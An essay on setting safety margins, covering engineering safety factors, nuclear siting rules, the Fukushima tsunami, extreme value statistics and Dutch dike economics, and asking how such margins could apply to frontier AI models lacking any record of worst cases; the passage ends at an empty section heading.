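# Setting safety margins for AI systems that have no record of worst cases

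## What a safety margin is and what it protects against

A safety margin is the distance between the worst conditions that designers expect a system to meet and the point at which the system fails. People have probably always left one, by using a thicker beam than the roof needs or raising a dike above the level of the last flood, but they started putting a number on it much later. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term "safety factor" to an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine, and notes that in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

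Engineers use a safety margin to decide how strong a thing must be. An engineer with a century of recorded flood levels can start from those. Nobody has a comparable record for the most advanced AI systems, yet lawmakers and companies have begun to ask for margins on them too. The terms have fairly settled meanings for beams, dikes and aircraft, so it helps to start there.

### Load, capacity and the distance between them

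Load is whatever pushes a system towards failure, such as the weight on a beam or the water against a dike. Capacity is the most the system can take. The safety margin is capacity minus load, and the safety factor is capacity divided by load. A beam that breaks at 15 tonnes and carries at most 10 has a margin of 5 tonnes and a safety factor of 1.5.

US federal regulations (eCFR) also prescribe a factor of 1.5 for airliners. They define the limit load as the largest load expected in service, and the ultimate load as the limit load times the factor. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

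The size of a safety margin depends on the load it is measured against. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the sea at Hoek van Holland reached 3.85 metres above the Dutch standard level in the flood of 1953. The Delta Commission, which advised on the country's defences afterwards, calculated that the water would have reached 5 metres if every contributing factor had been at its maximum at the same time. If a dike there failed at 6 metres (an invented figure), its margin would be 2.15 metres over the recorded flood but only 1 metre, less than half as much, over the commission's level.

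The same dike shows why some fields prefer to express a margin as a distance rather than a ratio. Dividing the dike's height of six metres by the water's five gives a factor of 1.2. Measuring both heights from a seabed ten metres lower gives 16/15, or about 1.07, though neither the dike nor the water has changed. A ratio is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as weight, whereas a distance requires only that the steps on the scale be equal. Hansson gives the example of air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft a minimum distance apart.

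In heavily regulated industries, designers do not choose the load on their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a nuclear plant's design basis as the range of conditions and events that the design explicitly takes into account, so that the plant can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. More severe events are "beyond design basis", and the plant may not survive them.

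Even the nuclear industry uses the term "safety margin" inconsistently. *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2005) calls it "a fuzzy term". Some analysts use it for the distance from the regulator's limit to the point of actual failure. Others also include the distance from the plant's calculated behaviour to the regulator's limit. A plant can therefore run very close to its legal limit and still be far from failure, provided that the regulator set the limit well below the point of failure. If the regulator misjudged that point, a plant could fail while fully complying with the limit.

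### What the margin is there to absorb

According to Hansson, a safety factor in structural mechanics has to compensate for five things: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how a structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error.

A safety margin protects against natural variation, among other things. Some winters bring higher water than others, and two beams from the same mill differ in strength. With enough measurements, an engineer can describe this spread as a probability distribution.

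A safety margin also protects against errors in the data or the model, such as a misread gauge, a formula applied outside its range, or an arithmetic mistake. Engineers won't discover that the formula for a dike is wrong by taking more measurements of the sea.

There are also causes that nobody has thought of. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, separates unforeseeable hazards from those that are known in principle but that the designers failed to recognise or chose to ignore. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes belong with the ignored hazards, because the designers had not dealt with the possible failure of a single sensor, the one measuring the angle of the wing to the airflow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, discuss this case and find no accident of a modern aircraft that came from a system failing to meet its safety requirements.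 Investigators traced the failures to the requirements themselves, which had left something out.

A safety margin protects well against variation, and against error if the error is smaller than the margin. It helps against unknown causes only when they happen to act through the load that the designers had in mind. An extra metre of dike height protects against an unpredicted surge, because a surge is still high water, but it does nothing about water seeping underneath. Hansson notes that engineers typically set a safety factor against one particular mechanism of failure, and may set a separate factor for another mechanism.

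### Safety factors or probabilities

A safety factor is a single multiplier, a cruder tool than calculating the chance of failure and building until that chance is low enough. The best-known defence of it comes from the philosophers Sven Ove Hansson and Niklas Möller, and rests on a distinction from decision theory. A decision is "under risk" when the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table, and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or too vague to use. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety engineering literature, with safety reserves as one of four main groups, and argues that important aspects of them make better sense once one separates risk from uncertainty. On this view, a safety factor guards against both.

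Hansson's case has two parts. The milder part concerns the tails, or far ends, of distributions. Engineers often have too little data on the strength of materials to tell one plausible curve from another, and curves that agree in the middle can differ greatly in the tails. For example, if a load has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the gamma and lognormal curves both put the chance of exceeding 150 at about 6%. But the lognormal curve puts the chance of exceeding 300 at about 1 in 20,000, roughly 20 times the gamma curve's 1 in 400,000. An engineer with fifty measurements has no way to choose between them.

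More radically, Hansson doubts that a calculation of risk can correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Any estimate of failure may rest on a wrong theory or a mistake. For example, a shipbuilder might have a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and the risk analysis might put the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be mistaken and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

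Advocates of probabilistic design reply that a safety factor does not show how likely failure is. They treat capacity, R, and load, S, as variable and compute the probability that R − S falls below zero. In the earlier example, the 10-tonne load and the 15-tonne beam capacity could be averages, with each varying along a bell curve. The chance of failure is then about 1 in 5,000 if both have a standard deviation of 1 tonne, and about 1 in 26 if both have a standard deviation of 2 tonnes, although the safety factor is 1.5 in both cases. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, an early statement of this position, concluded that no single value of the factor has engineering significance and that the probability of failure should replace it.

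*Probabilistic Design of Sea Defences* (Bakker and Vrijling) compared the Dutch rules for dikes and dunes with a rough probabilistic method and found differences of a factor of 1,000 in the probability of failure. Fixed rules can also waste money. Denmark has committed to considering a probabilistic assessment for every bridge that fails the conventional check. *Sustainable Upgrading of Existing Bridges by Reliability-Based Assessment* (Nielsen, Roldsgaard and Honfi, 2023) reports that recent assessments raised the permitted traffic load by up to 60%, because the bridges had strength that the simpler method could not account for.

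Vrouwenvelder also answers the objection that some uncertainties have no probability. Structural engineers generally treat probability as Bayesian, meaning a degree of belief that they revise as evidence comes in, which can cover ignorance as well as chance. In principle, the method can therefore include every uncertainty. But Vrouwenvelder grants that in practice engineers still rely on robust design and quality assurance too, which is close to conceding Hansson's point. An engineer can always assign a degree of belief to a mechanism that nobody has imagined, but it is much less clear that this number should decide whether to include a safeguard such as a ship's lifeboats.

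*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that the two approaches complement each other, and aviation rules already combine them. Since 2024, the US rules for airliners have based the safety factor required after an onboard system fails on how probable the failure is and how long the aircraft is likely to fly in that state. If the probability of the failure is greater than one in a thousand per flight hour, the full factor of 1.5 applies for the rest of the flight. Rarer failures can justify a smaller factor, but the crew must be told of any failure that brings the factor below 1.25.

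That compromise requires known failure rates, and the safety factor similarly depends on past experience, though its defenders mention this less often. Clausen and Cantwell observe in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* that safety factors are accepted partly because they seem to work, an impression that may itself rest on scarce information. Hansson's argument gives a good reason to keep a margin when probabilities are unknown, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be. Bridge-builders have used long experience to decide that.

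### Three ways to lack a precedent

People call a system "unprecedented" in three different situations, and each leaves the engineer with different material.

The record may be too short to contain the worst case. The Delta Commission's data put the chance of a 5-metre sea level at about 1 in 10,000 a year, so a century of measurements would have had only about a 1% chance of including one. Still, the engineer has a hundred years of measurements of the quantity that matters, taken at the relevant place.

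The record may instead come from a different system. Toxicologists routinely rely on such records because they cannot ethically poison people to find the harmful dose. As Clausen and Cantwell describe the method, they take the highest dose that had no observed ill effect in animals, divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than the animals tested, and commonly divide by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. With both divisions, a harmless dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in mice becomes 0.5 milligrams per kilogram for humans. Further divisors cover studies that were too short or incomplete. The rule assumes that a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one and that the two species do not differ too much in sensitivity. If a substance turns out to affect humans far more strongly than rats, the divisor needs to be larger.

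Finally, there may be no record at all, because the event has never happened to this system or to anything much like it.

AI in cars, aircraft and industrial plants mostly has a short record or a borrowed one. The software may be new, but the load is still measured in metres, seconds or degrees, and human drivers and conventional control systems have left long records of the collisions and overpressures it could cause. Engineers can also restrict the conditions in which the AI operates. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the "operational design domain" of an automated car, which fixes the conditions it may drive in, and the protection envelope of a nuclear plant, which sets bounds on pressure, temperature and flow. A simple, separate guard can enforce such bounds even if nobody fully understands the component it guards.

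### Frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The same model may write software, answer medical questions or act as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. It is also a foundation model, meaning that other companies build it into their own products. Ordinary safety engineering begins by describing a system's surroundings and asking what could go wrong there, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a foundation model does not know those surroundings. American aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying software only as part of a particular aircraft.

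The harms that people fear most from AI are help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over the systems. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this list too narrow. They would add mass unemployment, work done worse by mediocre systems, and a slow loss of trust in institutions, none of which requires a malicious user. The toxicologists' assumption that less is safer does not fully apply here, because some of these harms come from AI that is not good enough, and a weaker model can be more harmful than a stronger one.

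There is no record of the catastrophes on the list. There is plenty of experience with everyday failures, but most of it comes from earlier, weaker models, and developers replace models so quickly that each one's own record stays short. Nobody has established a safety factor for going from one model to the next, comparable to the factor of 10 that toxicologists use.

Severity has no obvious unit either. Deaths and money measure the damage afterwards, and they depend on who used the model, with what equipment, and against what defences. Developers can measure capability in advance, usually as a score on a set of test tasks, and company policies often set their thresholds by capability. But a test score describes only the model, whereas a water gauge at a dike measures the load where it meets the dike's capacity. A rise from 60 to 70 on a test also need not add as much danger as a rise from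 70 to 80, and a score of zero does not mean zero danger. So neither subtracting scores to get a margin nor dividing them to get a safety factor has a fixed meaning.

The nuclear industry faces a milder form of this problem. Its successive margins come in different physical units, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that they do not simply add up to one margin for the plant. The agency instead estimates how often all conceivable accident sequences combined would exceed a given limit. Analysts can build that estimate for a reactor from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but a frontier model has no parts with known failure rates.

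## Designing for the worst event on record

An engineer who has no failure rates can design for the worst event on record and add a safety margin. The method is old, needs little mathematics, and is still part of the law for American nuclear plants.

### General Design Criterion 2

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors against General Design Criteria that date from 1971. Criterion 2 covers natural hazards. *Appendix A to Part 100*, CustomsMobile's copy of the NRC's older siting rules, repeats the criterion's general requirement that whatever is important to safety must withstand earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, floods, tsunamis and seiches (standing waves in enclosed water) and still do its job.

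The criterion's main requirement for the design basis is appropriate consideration of the most severe natural phenomena historically reported for the site and its surroundings, with enough margin for the limited accuracy, quantity and time span of the data. Designers must also combine the hazard with normal and accident conditions at the plant, and account for the importance of each safety function.

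How strict the criterion is depends on how its loose terms are read. "Historically reported" covers more than instrument readings, so an event described in a chronicle can count. "Surrounding area" lets engineers use a disaster that happened nearby, but the criterion gives no distance. An applicant may give an event "appropriate consideration" and still conclude that it could not happen at the site.

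The margin has to cover data that are inaccurate, too few or collected over too short a period. A tide gauge may have shown 3 metres when the water stood at 3.3. A long coast may have had only two gauges, neither of them where the flood was highest. Or the gauges may have been running for only twenty years. A better gauge improves accuracy at once, but a longer record takes years to collect. Criterion 2 gives no number for "sufficient" margin, whereas the aviation rules set a factor of 1.5. The criterion also covers only faults in the data, so an engineer who followed it exactly would add nothing for a wrong theory or an unknown mechanism of failure, both of which Hansson expects a safety factor to cover.

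### What the 2026 proposal would change

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule published on 16 July 2026, would leave the wording of Criterion 2 unchanged. It would revise eight other criteria, including those on electric power, emergency cooling and containment, and delete the siting appendix that repeats the general duty. It would also amend the introduction to the criteria. Applicants could justify departing from any criterion, including Criterion 2, in the licence application, without a separate exemption. The NRC says its review of the justification would stay the same.

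The proposal would do more to change how the NRC decides which events belong in the design basis. An executive order of May 2025 told the agency to adopt "data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on credible and realistic risks. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

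The thresholds are in a draft guide, and *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes how they would work. If the event that starts an accident has a frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, it would belong to the design basis, and the applicant would have to analyse it with the traditional conservative methods. If the frequency is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the event would be beyond design basis, and realistic assumptions would be enough. Applicants could generally leave out anything rarer. Engineers would use the upper 95% confidence bound on the frequency to sort events into the two upper classes, so a poorly known hazard would land in the stricter class more easily than a well-known one with the same best estimate.

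The NRC notes that it has long used numerical thresholds to choose design values for high winds, floods and earthquakes. So although Criterion 2 still refers to the worst event reported, in practice the design event is increasingly chosen by its exceedance probability, the chance that a given severity is surpassed in a year. Estimating that chance for events rarer than any on record requires extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates beyond the data.

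The advisory committee broadly supports the proposal but warns that the drive to remove prescriptive requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities. The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026, according to *Executive Order 14300* (2026), its slides for a public meeting in August.

### Fukushima Daiichi

Criterion 2 did not apply to the Japanese plant at Fukushima Daiichi, but its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), started from the same idea. According to a TEPCO timeline, the plant won approval between 1966 and 1972 on the basis of a water level of 3.122 metres, derived from the tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. (Heights here are above the local port datum, which is close to mean sea level.) The site was originally a high bluff, and the American Nuclear Society notes that TEPCO was allowed to dig it down for easier access from the port.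 The main buildings stood about 10 metres above the datum.

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants, and TEPCO applied it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the new level was 5.4 to 5.7 metres, and the measures that followed included raising pumps, making buildings watertight and drafting new procedures. By 2009, newer data on the sea floor and the tides had raised the upper figure to 6.1 metres. That was roughly double TEPCO's original level, which would be a generous margin in most branches of engineering.

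Meanwhile, there was evidence that much higher tsunamis were possible. In 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that a great tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off the north-east coast, including off Fukushima. The Jogan tsunami of 869 had also flooded the Sendai plain, north of the plant, and left layers of sand that geologists could map. In 2008 TEPCO ran trial calculations on both, and each suggested that the water could rise above 8.4 metres. The more severe one used the source of an 1896 earthquake from further north, moved to lie off Fukushima. It gave about 10 metres at the shore and 15.7 metres where the water would run up onto the southern part of the site.

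TEPCO did not build for these numbers. It asked the civil engineers' society to study the possible wave sources further, and explained the Jogan calculation to the regulator in late summer 2009. The head of the regulator's earthquake-safety section later said he first saw the estimates at a meeting on 7 March 2011, where he told the company it needed to respond quickly if the estimates were true. A TEPCO spokeswoman pointed out that the government had ordered no immediate action, and described the findings as inconclusive.

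The tsunami came four days after that meeting. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* puts the flood marks at 14 to 15 metres, so the water stood 4 to 5 metres deep around most of the main buildings on the seaward side. The flooding knocked out the plant's electric power, the cooling failed, and three reactors melted down.

### The method's failure and the company's

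A conscientious company could also have made the first mistake. The 1960 tsunami came from an earthquake on the other side of the Pacific, so its height at the port gave engineers almost no information about an earthquake just offshore. The regulatory system also did not require anyone to reassess the risk. A Greenpeace report on the lessons of Fukushima cites the finding that TEPCO's only re-evaluation, in 2002, was voluntary and that the regulator did not review it.

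The method also had trouble with places that had no recorded events. When the Japan Society of Civil Engineers turned to a probabilistic approach, it had no data on past tsunamis off Fukushima Prefecture and therefore no wave source model for that stretch of sea, Nuclear Engineering International reports. An empty record can easily lead to a calculation that assumes no danger. The society acknowledges that its 2002 method supplied the assumed tsunami height at Fukushima and that the method's developers were later criticised.

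But TEPCO did not apply even the historical method properly. Synolakis and Kânoğlu, in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, argue that the company grossly underestimated the earthquake it should design for. Its 6.1-metre figure appears to rest on studies of magnitude 7.5 earthquakes, although earthquakes of up to magnitude 8.6 had been recorded on the same coast. A magnitude 8.6 earthquake releases about 45 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.5. International investigators also faulted TEPCO for leaving out longer-term historical data, against recommended practice. Jogan was more than eleven centuries old, but Criterion 2 sets no age limit, so a strict reading of "historically reported" would have required TEPCO to consider it.

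Acting on the 2008 calculation might not have prevented the accident. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable, reasoning that the earthquake and tsunami were so much larger than the calculation had assumed that a sea wall based on it would probably not have kept the water out. Watertight rooms for the backup generators might have worked better, because they depend less on predicting the tsunami's height accurately.

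Fukushima is weaker evidence against designing for the worst event on record than it first appears, because TEPCO set aside a part of the record that contained a warning. A better test of the method is to assume that engineers use the whole record honestly, then ask how often later events will exceed the worst one in it, and by how much.

### How soon a record falls

Suppose that engineers know the highest water level in each of the last T years, and that the plant will run for another L years. Suppose also that the years are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any of the probabilities. Then, leaving ties aside, the highest of all T + L years is equally likely to be any one of them. The old record falls during the plant's life exactly when that highest year is one of the L still to come. The chance of this is

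L / (T + L).

With a century of data and a 40-year life, the chance that a structure will face an event worse than any on record is 40/140, or 29%. Engineers can calculate this without knowing the shape of the distribution, so it is the same for gentle hazards and violent ones.

A longer record makes it much less likely that a future event will exceed the worst one recorded. When the plant was approved in 1966, a record going back to the Jogan tsunami would have covered about 1,100 years, and the chance of a worse event within 40 years would have been about 3.5%. That assumes the chronicles and sand layers had missed nothing larger.

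For a single year, L is 1 and the chance is 1/(T + 1). Meeting the NRC's threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year from the record alone would take 9,999 years of data. The American Nuclear Society states that US plants are built for the worst natural events of the past 10,000 years, including any that are only "estimated to have happened". It infers that a combination of earthquake and flood so far beyond the design basis should not happen in the United States. That inference is too confident, because even a perfect 10,000-year record has a 0.4% chance of being beaten at a given site over 40 years. With fifty independent sites, the chance that at least one record is beaten is about 18%, and the several kinds of hazard at each site raise it further. A plant may survive an event that beats the record if its margin is large enough. But no one has measured floods for 10,000 years, so most of the flood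 record must be estimated.

Real years are often not exchangeable. If the sea is rising, later years are worse than earlier ones and 29% is too low. Strain on a fault can also build up over centuries, in which case a quiet hundred years may be a reason to worry more about the next hundred.

### How far a record is beaten

To estimate how large the next record-breaking event will be, engineers need to know the shape of the distribution, especially its tail. The dangerous case is a heavy tail, in which the largest events can be many times larger than all earlier ones. The usual model is a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x is proportional to x^−α above some level. The smaller the tail index α, the heavier the tail. Doubling the size divides the chance of exceeding it by 8 if α is 3, but only by about 2.8 if α is 1.5.

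Call the record M, and consider only the events that beat it. The share of them that exceed k times the record is

(kM)^−α / M^−α = k^−α.

Adding up these shares over all values of k from 1 upwards gives an average overshoot of 1/(α − 1) times the old record, M. The average record-beating event is therefore 1 + 1/(α − 1), or α/(α − 1), times M. For α = 3 that is 1.5 times the old record, and for α = 1.5 it is three times. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so in practice some physical limit has to cut off the tail.

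With a 50% margin, the plant can withstand an event 1.5 times as large as the record. Of the events that beat the record, a fraction 1.5^−α will also exceed this limit. That fraction is 30% for α = 3 and 54% for the heavier tail, α = 1.5.

How often this happens depends on both the frequency and the size of record-beating events. A factor of k on the record makes dangerous events rarer by k^α, which has the same effect as lengthening the record from T years to T × k^α years. The chance that an event overtops the margin at some point in the plant's life is then about

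L / (L + T × k^α).

By this calculation, a 50% margin makes 100 years of data equivalent to 338 years if α is 3, but only 184 years if α is 1.5. The table gives results for a 100-year record.

| Tail index α | Average record-beating event | Share that overtops a 50% margin | Chance that a 50% margin is overtopped within 40 years | Factor on the record needed for 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
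| 1.5 | 3 times the record | 54% | 18% | 22 |
| 2 | 2 times the record | 44% | 15% | 10 |
| 3 | 1.5 times the record | 30% | 11% | 4.6 |

The last column is the most troubling for designing from the record. A plant with a century of data and a heavy-tailed hazard would have to withstand between 4.6 and 22 times the worst event so far to meet a target of 1 in 10,000 a year. A factor of 22 is too large to be called a margin for the limited period of the data. Engineers also cannot estimate α confidently from the record, because the estimate depends on the largest events, and a century contains few of those.

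The 2011 flood reached about 4.6 times the level that TEPCO had taken from the Chilean tsunami. If flood levels follow a power law with α = 1.5, one in ten floods that beat the record would reach at least 4.6 times the record. With α = 3, one in a hundred would. One flood is not enough to tell which value is closer to the truth, or whether a power law is the right model.

Many hazards have thinner tails. At Hoek van Holland, the Delta Commission assigned a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year to a water level only about 30% above that of the 1953 flood. A 50% margin over the worst event on record would have been ample there but useless at Fukushima.

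### The Lucretius problem, and having no record at all

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of treating the worst known event as the worst possible one. The term, from *Antifragile* (2012), refers to the Roman poet's remark that a fool takes the tallest mountain he has seen to be the tallest in existence. Taleb argues that the worst event on record had no precedent when it happened, so anyone who had planned around the record the day before would have prepared for something smaller.

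Taleb's warning is correct, but it doesn't show how much to worry. If years are exchangeable, the nth year sets a new record with probability 1/n. A century then produces an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about five records, nearly three of them in the first ten years. New records become rarer over time, so an old one deserves some trust, at least as a guide to how soon it will be broken. The warning matters most when the historical record is short or the tail is heavy. Fukushima, which Taleb also uses as an example, fits only partly, because larger earthquakes and the Jogan tsunami were already known precedents.

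With no record, T is zero, and L/(T + L) equals 1 for any L. This means only that the first event will set the record, however small it is. It doesn't mean that disaster is certain, and it gives no information about the event's size or date. The formulas for size don't help, because they are all multiples of M, which doesn't exist yet. Increasing the margin doesn't help either, because T × k^α is zero for every value of k. All of Criterion 2's allowances for limited data also require at least some data.

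Nuclear regulators face a mild version of this problem with new types of reactor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards points out that some of the severe accidents US rules require applicants to consider came from experience with water-cooled reactors. The committee thinks analysing those accidents is necessary but may not be sufficient for designs with unfamiliar coolants and little operating history. It says such designs appear to need a separate assessment of defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not cause an accident.

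Frontier AI has a record of everyday failures, but weaker models produced most of it, so exchangeability fails badly. A company that took the worst incident so far as M and added 50% would be in much the same position as TEPCO in 1966, with an accurate measurement of an event from a different source. The damage from a model that could only draft fraudulent emails is a poor guide to the damage possible from one that can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

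## Estimating events larger than any on record

Dutch engineers began to move away from designing for the worst event on record about thirty years before American regulators adopted that rule in Criterion 2. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) recounts the change. In 1939 one of the engineers, P. J. Wemelsfelder, calculated how often high tides at Hoek van Holland had exceeded each level between 1888 and 1937, and plotted the frequencies on logarithmic paper. They lay very close to a straight line, so each equal step up in water level made an exceedance rarer by the same factor. A government committee appointed in 1940 concluded that floods had no upper limit of any practical use. The sea could therefore overtop any dike, and engineers had to decide what exceedance probability they would accept.

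The flood of February 1953 killed about 1,800 people and cost the Netherlands roughly a tenth of its GDP, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*. It rose far above the highest flood previously known there, yet it was no freak by the standard of Wemelsfelder's plot. Van Dantzig gives an updated line for Hoek van Holland,

h = 2.03 − 0.75 log₁₀ p,

where h is the water level in metres and p is the chance that the sea exceeds it in a given year. The 3.85 metres of 1953 correspond to a p of about 1 in 270. A dike that could only just hold back that much water would have had a 17% chance of flooding within 50 years. Setting p to 1 in 10,000 gives 5.03 metres, which is the Delta Commission's level.

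### Extreme value theory

Wemelsfelder's straight line is a special case of a general method for extrapolating from extremes. Engineers first discard most of the data, because ordinary tides provide little information about extreme floods. They can divide the record into blocks, usually years, and keep the highest value in each ("block maxima"). Or they can set a high threshold and keep every event that exceeds it ("threshold exceedances"), which keeps more useful data when one winter has several severe storms. In both cases the events should be independent, so two high tides in the same storm count once.

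Next they fit a curve. The theory supplies its general form, much as the central limit theorem supplies the bell curve for averages. If the maxima of longer and longer blocks settle into any stable shape after rescaling, that shape belongs to a single family, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. Exceedances of a high threshold u have a matching family. The chance that an event which passes u also passes u + y is approximately

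(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, in metres for a flood, and ξ is the shape parameter, which matters most far from the data:

- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which is Wemelsfelder's straight line.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. It is a power law with the tail index α equal to 1/ξ, so an α of 3 corresponds to a ξ of 0.33.
- If ξ is negative, there is a ceiling at u + σ/|ξ| that no event can pass.

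The last step is to extend the curve beyond the recorded events. If events exceed the threshold u an average of λ times a year, the level with a small probability p of being exceeded in a given year is u + (σ/ξ)((λ/p)^ξ − 1), or u + σ ln(λ/p) when ξ is zero.

The table applies this to Hoek van Holland. The threshold is 2.03 metres, which is exceeded once a year according to the line, and σ is 0.33 metres. Only ξ differs between the columns.

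| Exceedance probability per year | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.70 m | 2.78 m | 2.87 m |
| 1 in 100 | 3.23 m | 3.53 m | 3.94 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.65 m | 4.28 m | 5.27 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.99 m | 5.03 m | 6.95 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 m | 5.78 m | 9.07 m |

The three curves differ by 17 centimetres at the level the sea exceeds once in ten years, and by almost 3 metres at the level it exceeds once in 10,000 years. A short record isn't enough to tell which curve is right. With the usual fitting method (maximum likelihood), the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n exceedances. Fifty years at one exceedance a year give a standard error of 0.14, so all three curves are well within the range consistent with the data. Engineers can lower the threshold to get more exceedances, but the added ones come from more ordinary weather.

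The tail may also contain more than one kind of event. Van Dantzig noticed that the highest floods at Hoek van Holland were consistently higher than the straight line predicted, and suspected that a different type of storm had caused them. A meteorologist, C. J. van der Ham, picked out storms that had followed paths within a narrow band of latitude, and these gave a clearly different line. An engineer whose record happened to contain none of these storms would have fitted a line that matched the record well but did not apply to them. Van Dantzig conceded that there were no grounds to assume the extrapolation would hold in the long run, but he used it because there were no reliable data from before 1888.

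### Van Dantzig's dike

An exceedance curve gives the chance of a flood at each dike height, but it doesn't tell the government how high to build. Van Dantzig treated that as a problem of minimising cost. Suppose that the present dike has a chance p₀ of being too low in any year, and that raising it by h metres reduces the chance to p₀e^(−ah). Each metre costs k, and a flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth V. The expected loss is then p₀e^(−ah)V a year. A fund that covers this loss for ever, at a yearly interest rate δ, must hold p₀e^(−ah)V/δ. The total cost is

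kh + p₀e^(−ah)V/δ,

plus the fixed cost of starting work, which affects whether to build but not how high. It pays to keep raising the dike until one more centimetre costs as much as the losses it prevents. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k = a·p₀·V·e^(−ah)/δ, and so h = (1/a)·ln(a·p₀·V/(δk)).

TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* applies the calculation to South Holland with the Delta Commission's figures. The potential loss was 24.2 billion guilders, raising the dike cost 40.1 million per metre, and the interest rate, after subtracting economic growth, was 1.5%. The dike was initially 3.25 metres high, with a flood probability p₀ of about 2% a year, and a was about 3 per metre. The best choice was to add about 2.6 metres, which gave a height of 5.83 metres and a flood probability of about 1 in 125,000 a year.

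Van Dantzig had limited trust in such figures. Several of his "doubtful constants" were little more than expert guesses, including how fast the dikes were sinking relative to the sea, which he put at 0.7 metres a century. Using the most pessimistic reasonable value for every constant gave a height of 6.73 metres. He thought this too pessimistic and suggested about 6 metres. Politicians eventually chose an exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000, which corresponded to a height of roughly 5 metres.

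Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" because it restores the same exceedance probability each time the dike is raised, even though economic growth has put more wealth behind the dike. The last metre would prevent larger losses than before for the same money, so it would pay to build higher. Eijgenraam shows that the probability of flooding should fall as wealth grows, to keep the expected yearly loss within fixed bounds. He repeated the calculation for Central Holland and found that the risk had grown in line with van Dantzig's pessimistic scenario, and that the chosen level of safety seemed too low.

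The dikes could also fail because the ground beneath or inside them gave way, a weakness that better statistics on water levels could not reveal. The Dutch standards applied to the height of the water, on the assumption that a well-built dike would fail only when water came over the top. TU Delft reports that river dikes designed for a 1-in-1,250 water level often had a failure probability of around 1 in 100 a year, because the ground could give way first. Partly for this reason, the Netherlands has since 2017 set its standards by the probability of flooding instead of the probability of high water.

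### When the loss is unknown or unlimited

The best height is not very sensitive to V, the estimated loss, because V appears in the formula only inside a logarithm. In South Holland, doubling V adds 23 centimetres to the best height. Multiplying it by ten adds 76 centimetres, which costs about 30 million guilders, a small sum compared with a potential loss of 24 billion. A government that knows V only to within a factor of ten can therefore use the high estimate.

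That works because the tail is thin. If the exceedance probability instead falls as a power of the height, h^(−α), the same minimisation gives a best height proportional to V^(1/(α+1)). A tenfold increase in the possible loss V then multiplies the best height by 1.8 if α is 3, and by 2.5 if α is 1.5. A builder facing a heavy tail therefore needs to know the possible loss much more accurately, and the probabilities at the best height are also harder to estimate.

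If V is unlimited, the formula has no answer, because the chance of a flood never reaches zero and the expected loss is therefore infinite at every height. The formula also has no answer for a finite V if wealth grows at the rate of interest, because the net rate is then zero.

Van Dantzig met this difficulty when he tried to account for deaths and for the survival of the country. Any value of a life that seemed acceptable by existing practice barely changed the dike height, and he thought it senseless to add a centimetre to account for the dead. He also expected the loss to jump once a flood left too few resources to reclaim the land, and to keep rising towards the point where "the whole national existence becomes impossible". He could estimate neither the probability nor the size of such a loss. He therefore multiplied V by a more or less arbitrary factor of 2, and insisted that the responsible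 authorities, not scientists, should choose the factor.

Authorities can also choose the probability directly, as the Dutch did. They then don't have to state a value for V, but their choice still implies one. With the South Holland figures, a probability of 1 in 10,000 is the best choice only if a flood would cost about 2 billion guilders. That is close to the damage in 1953 and about a twelfth of the commission's estimate of the potential loss.

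### The rules for nuclear plants

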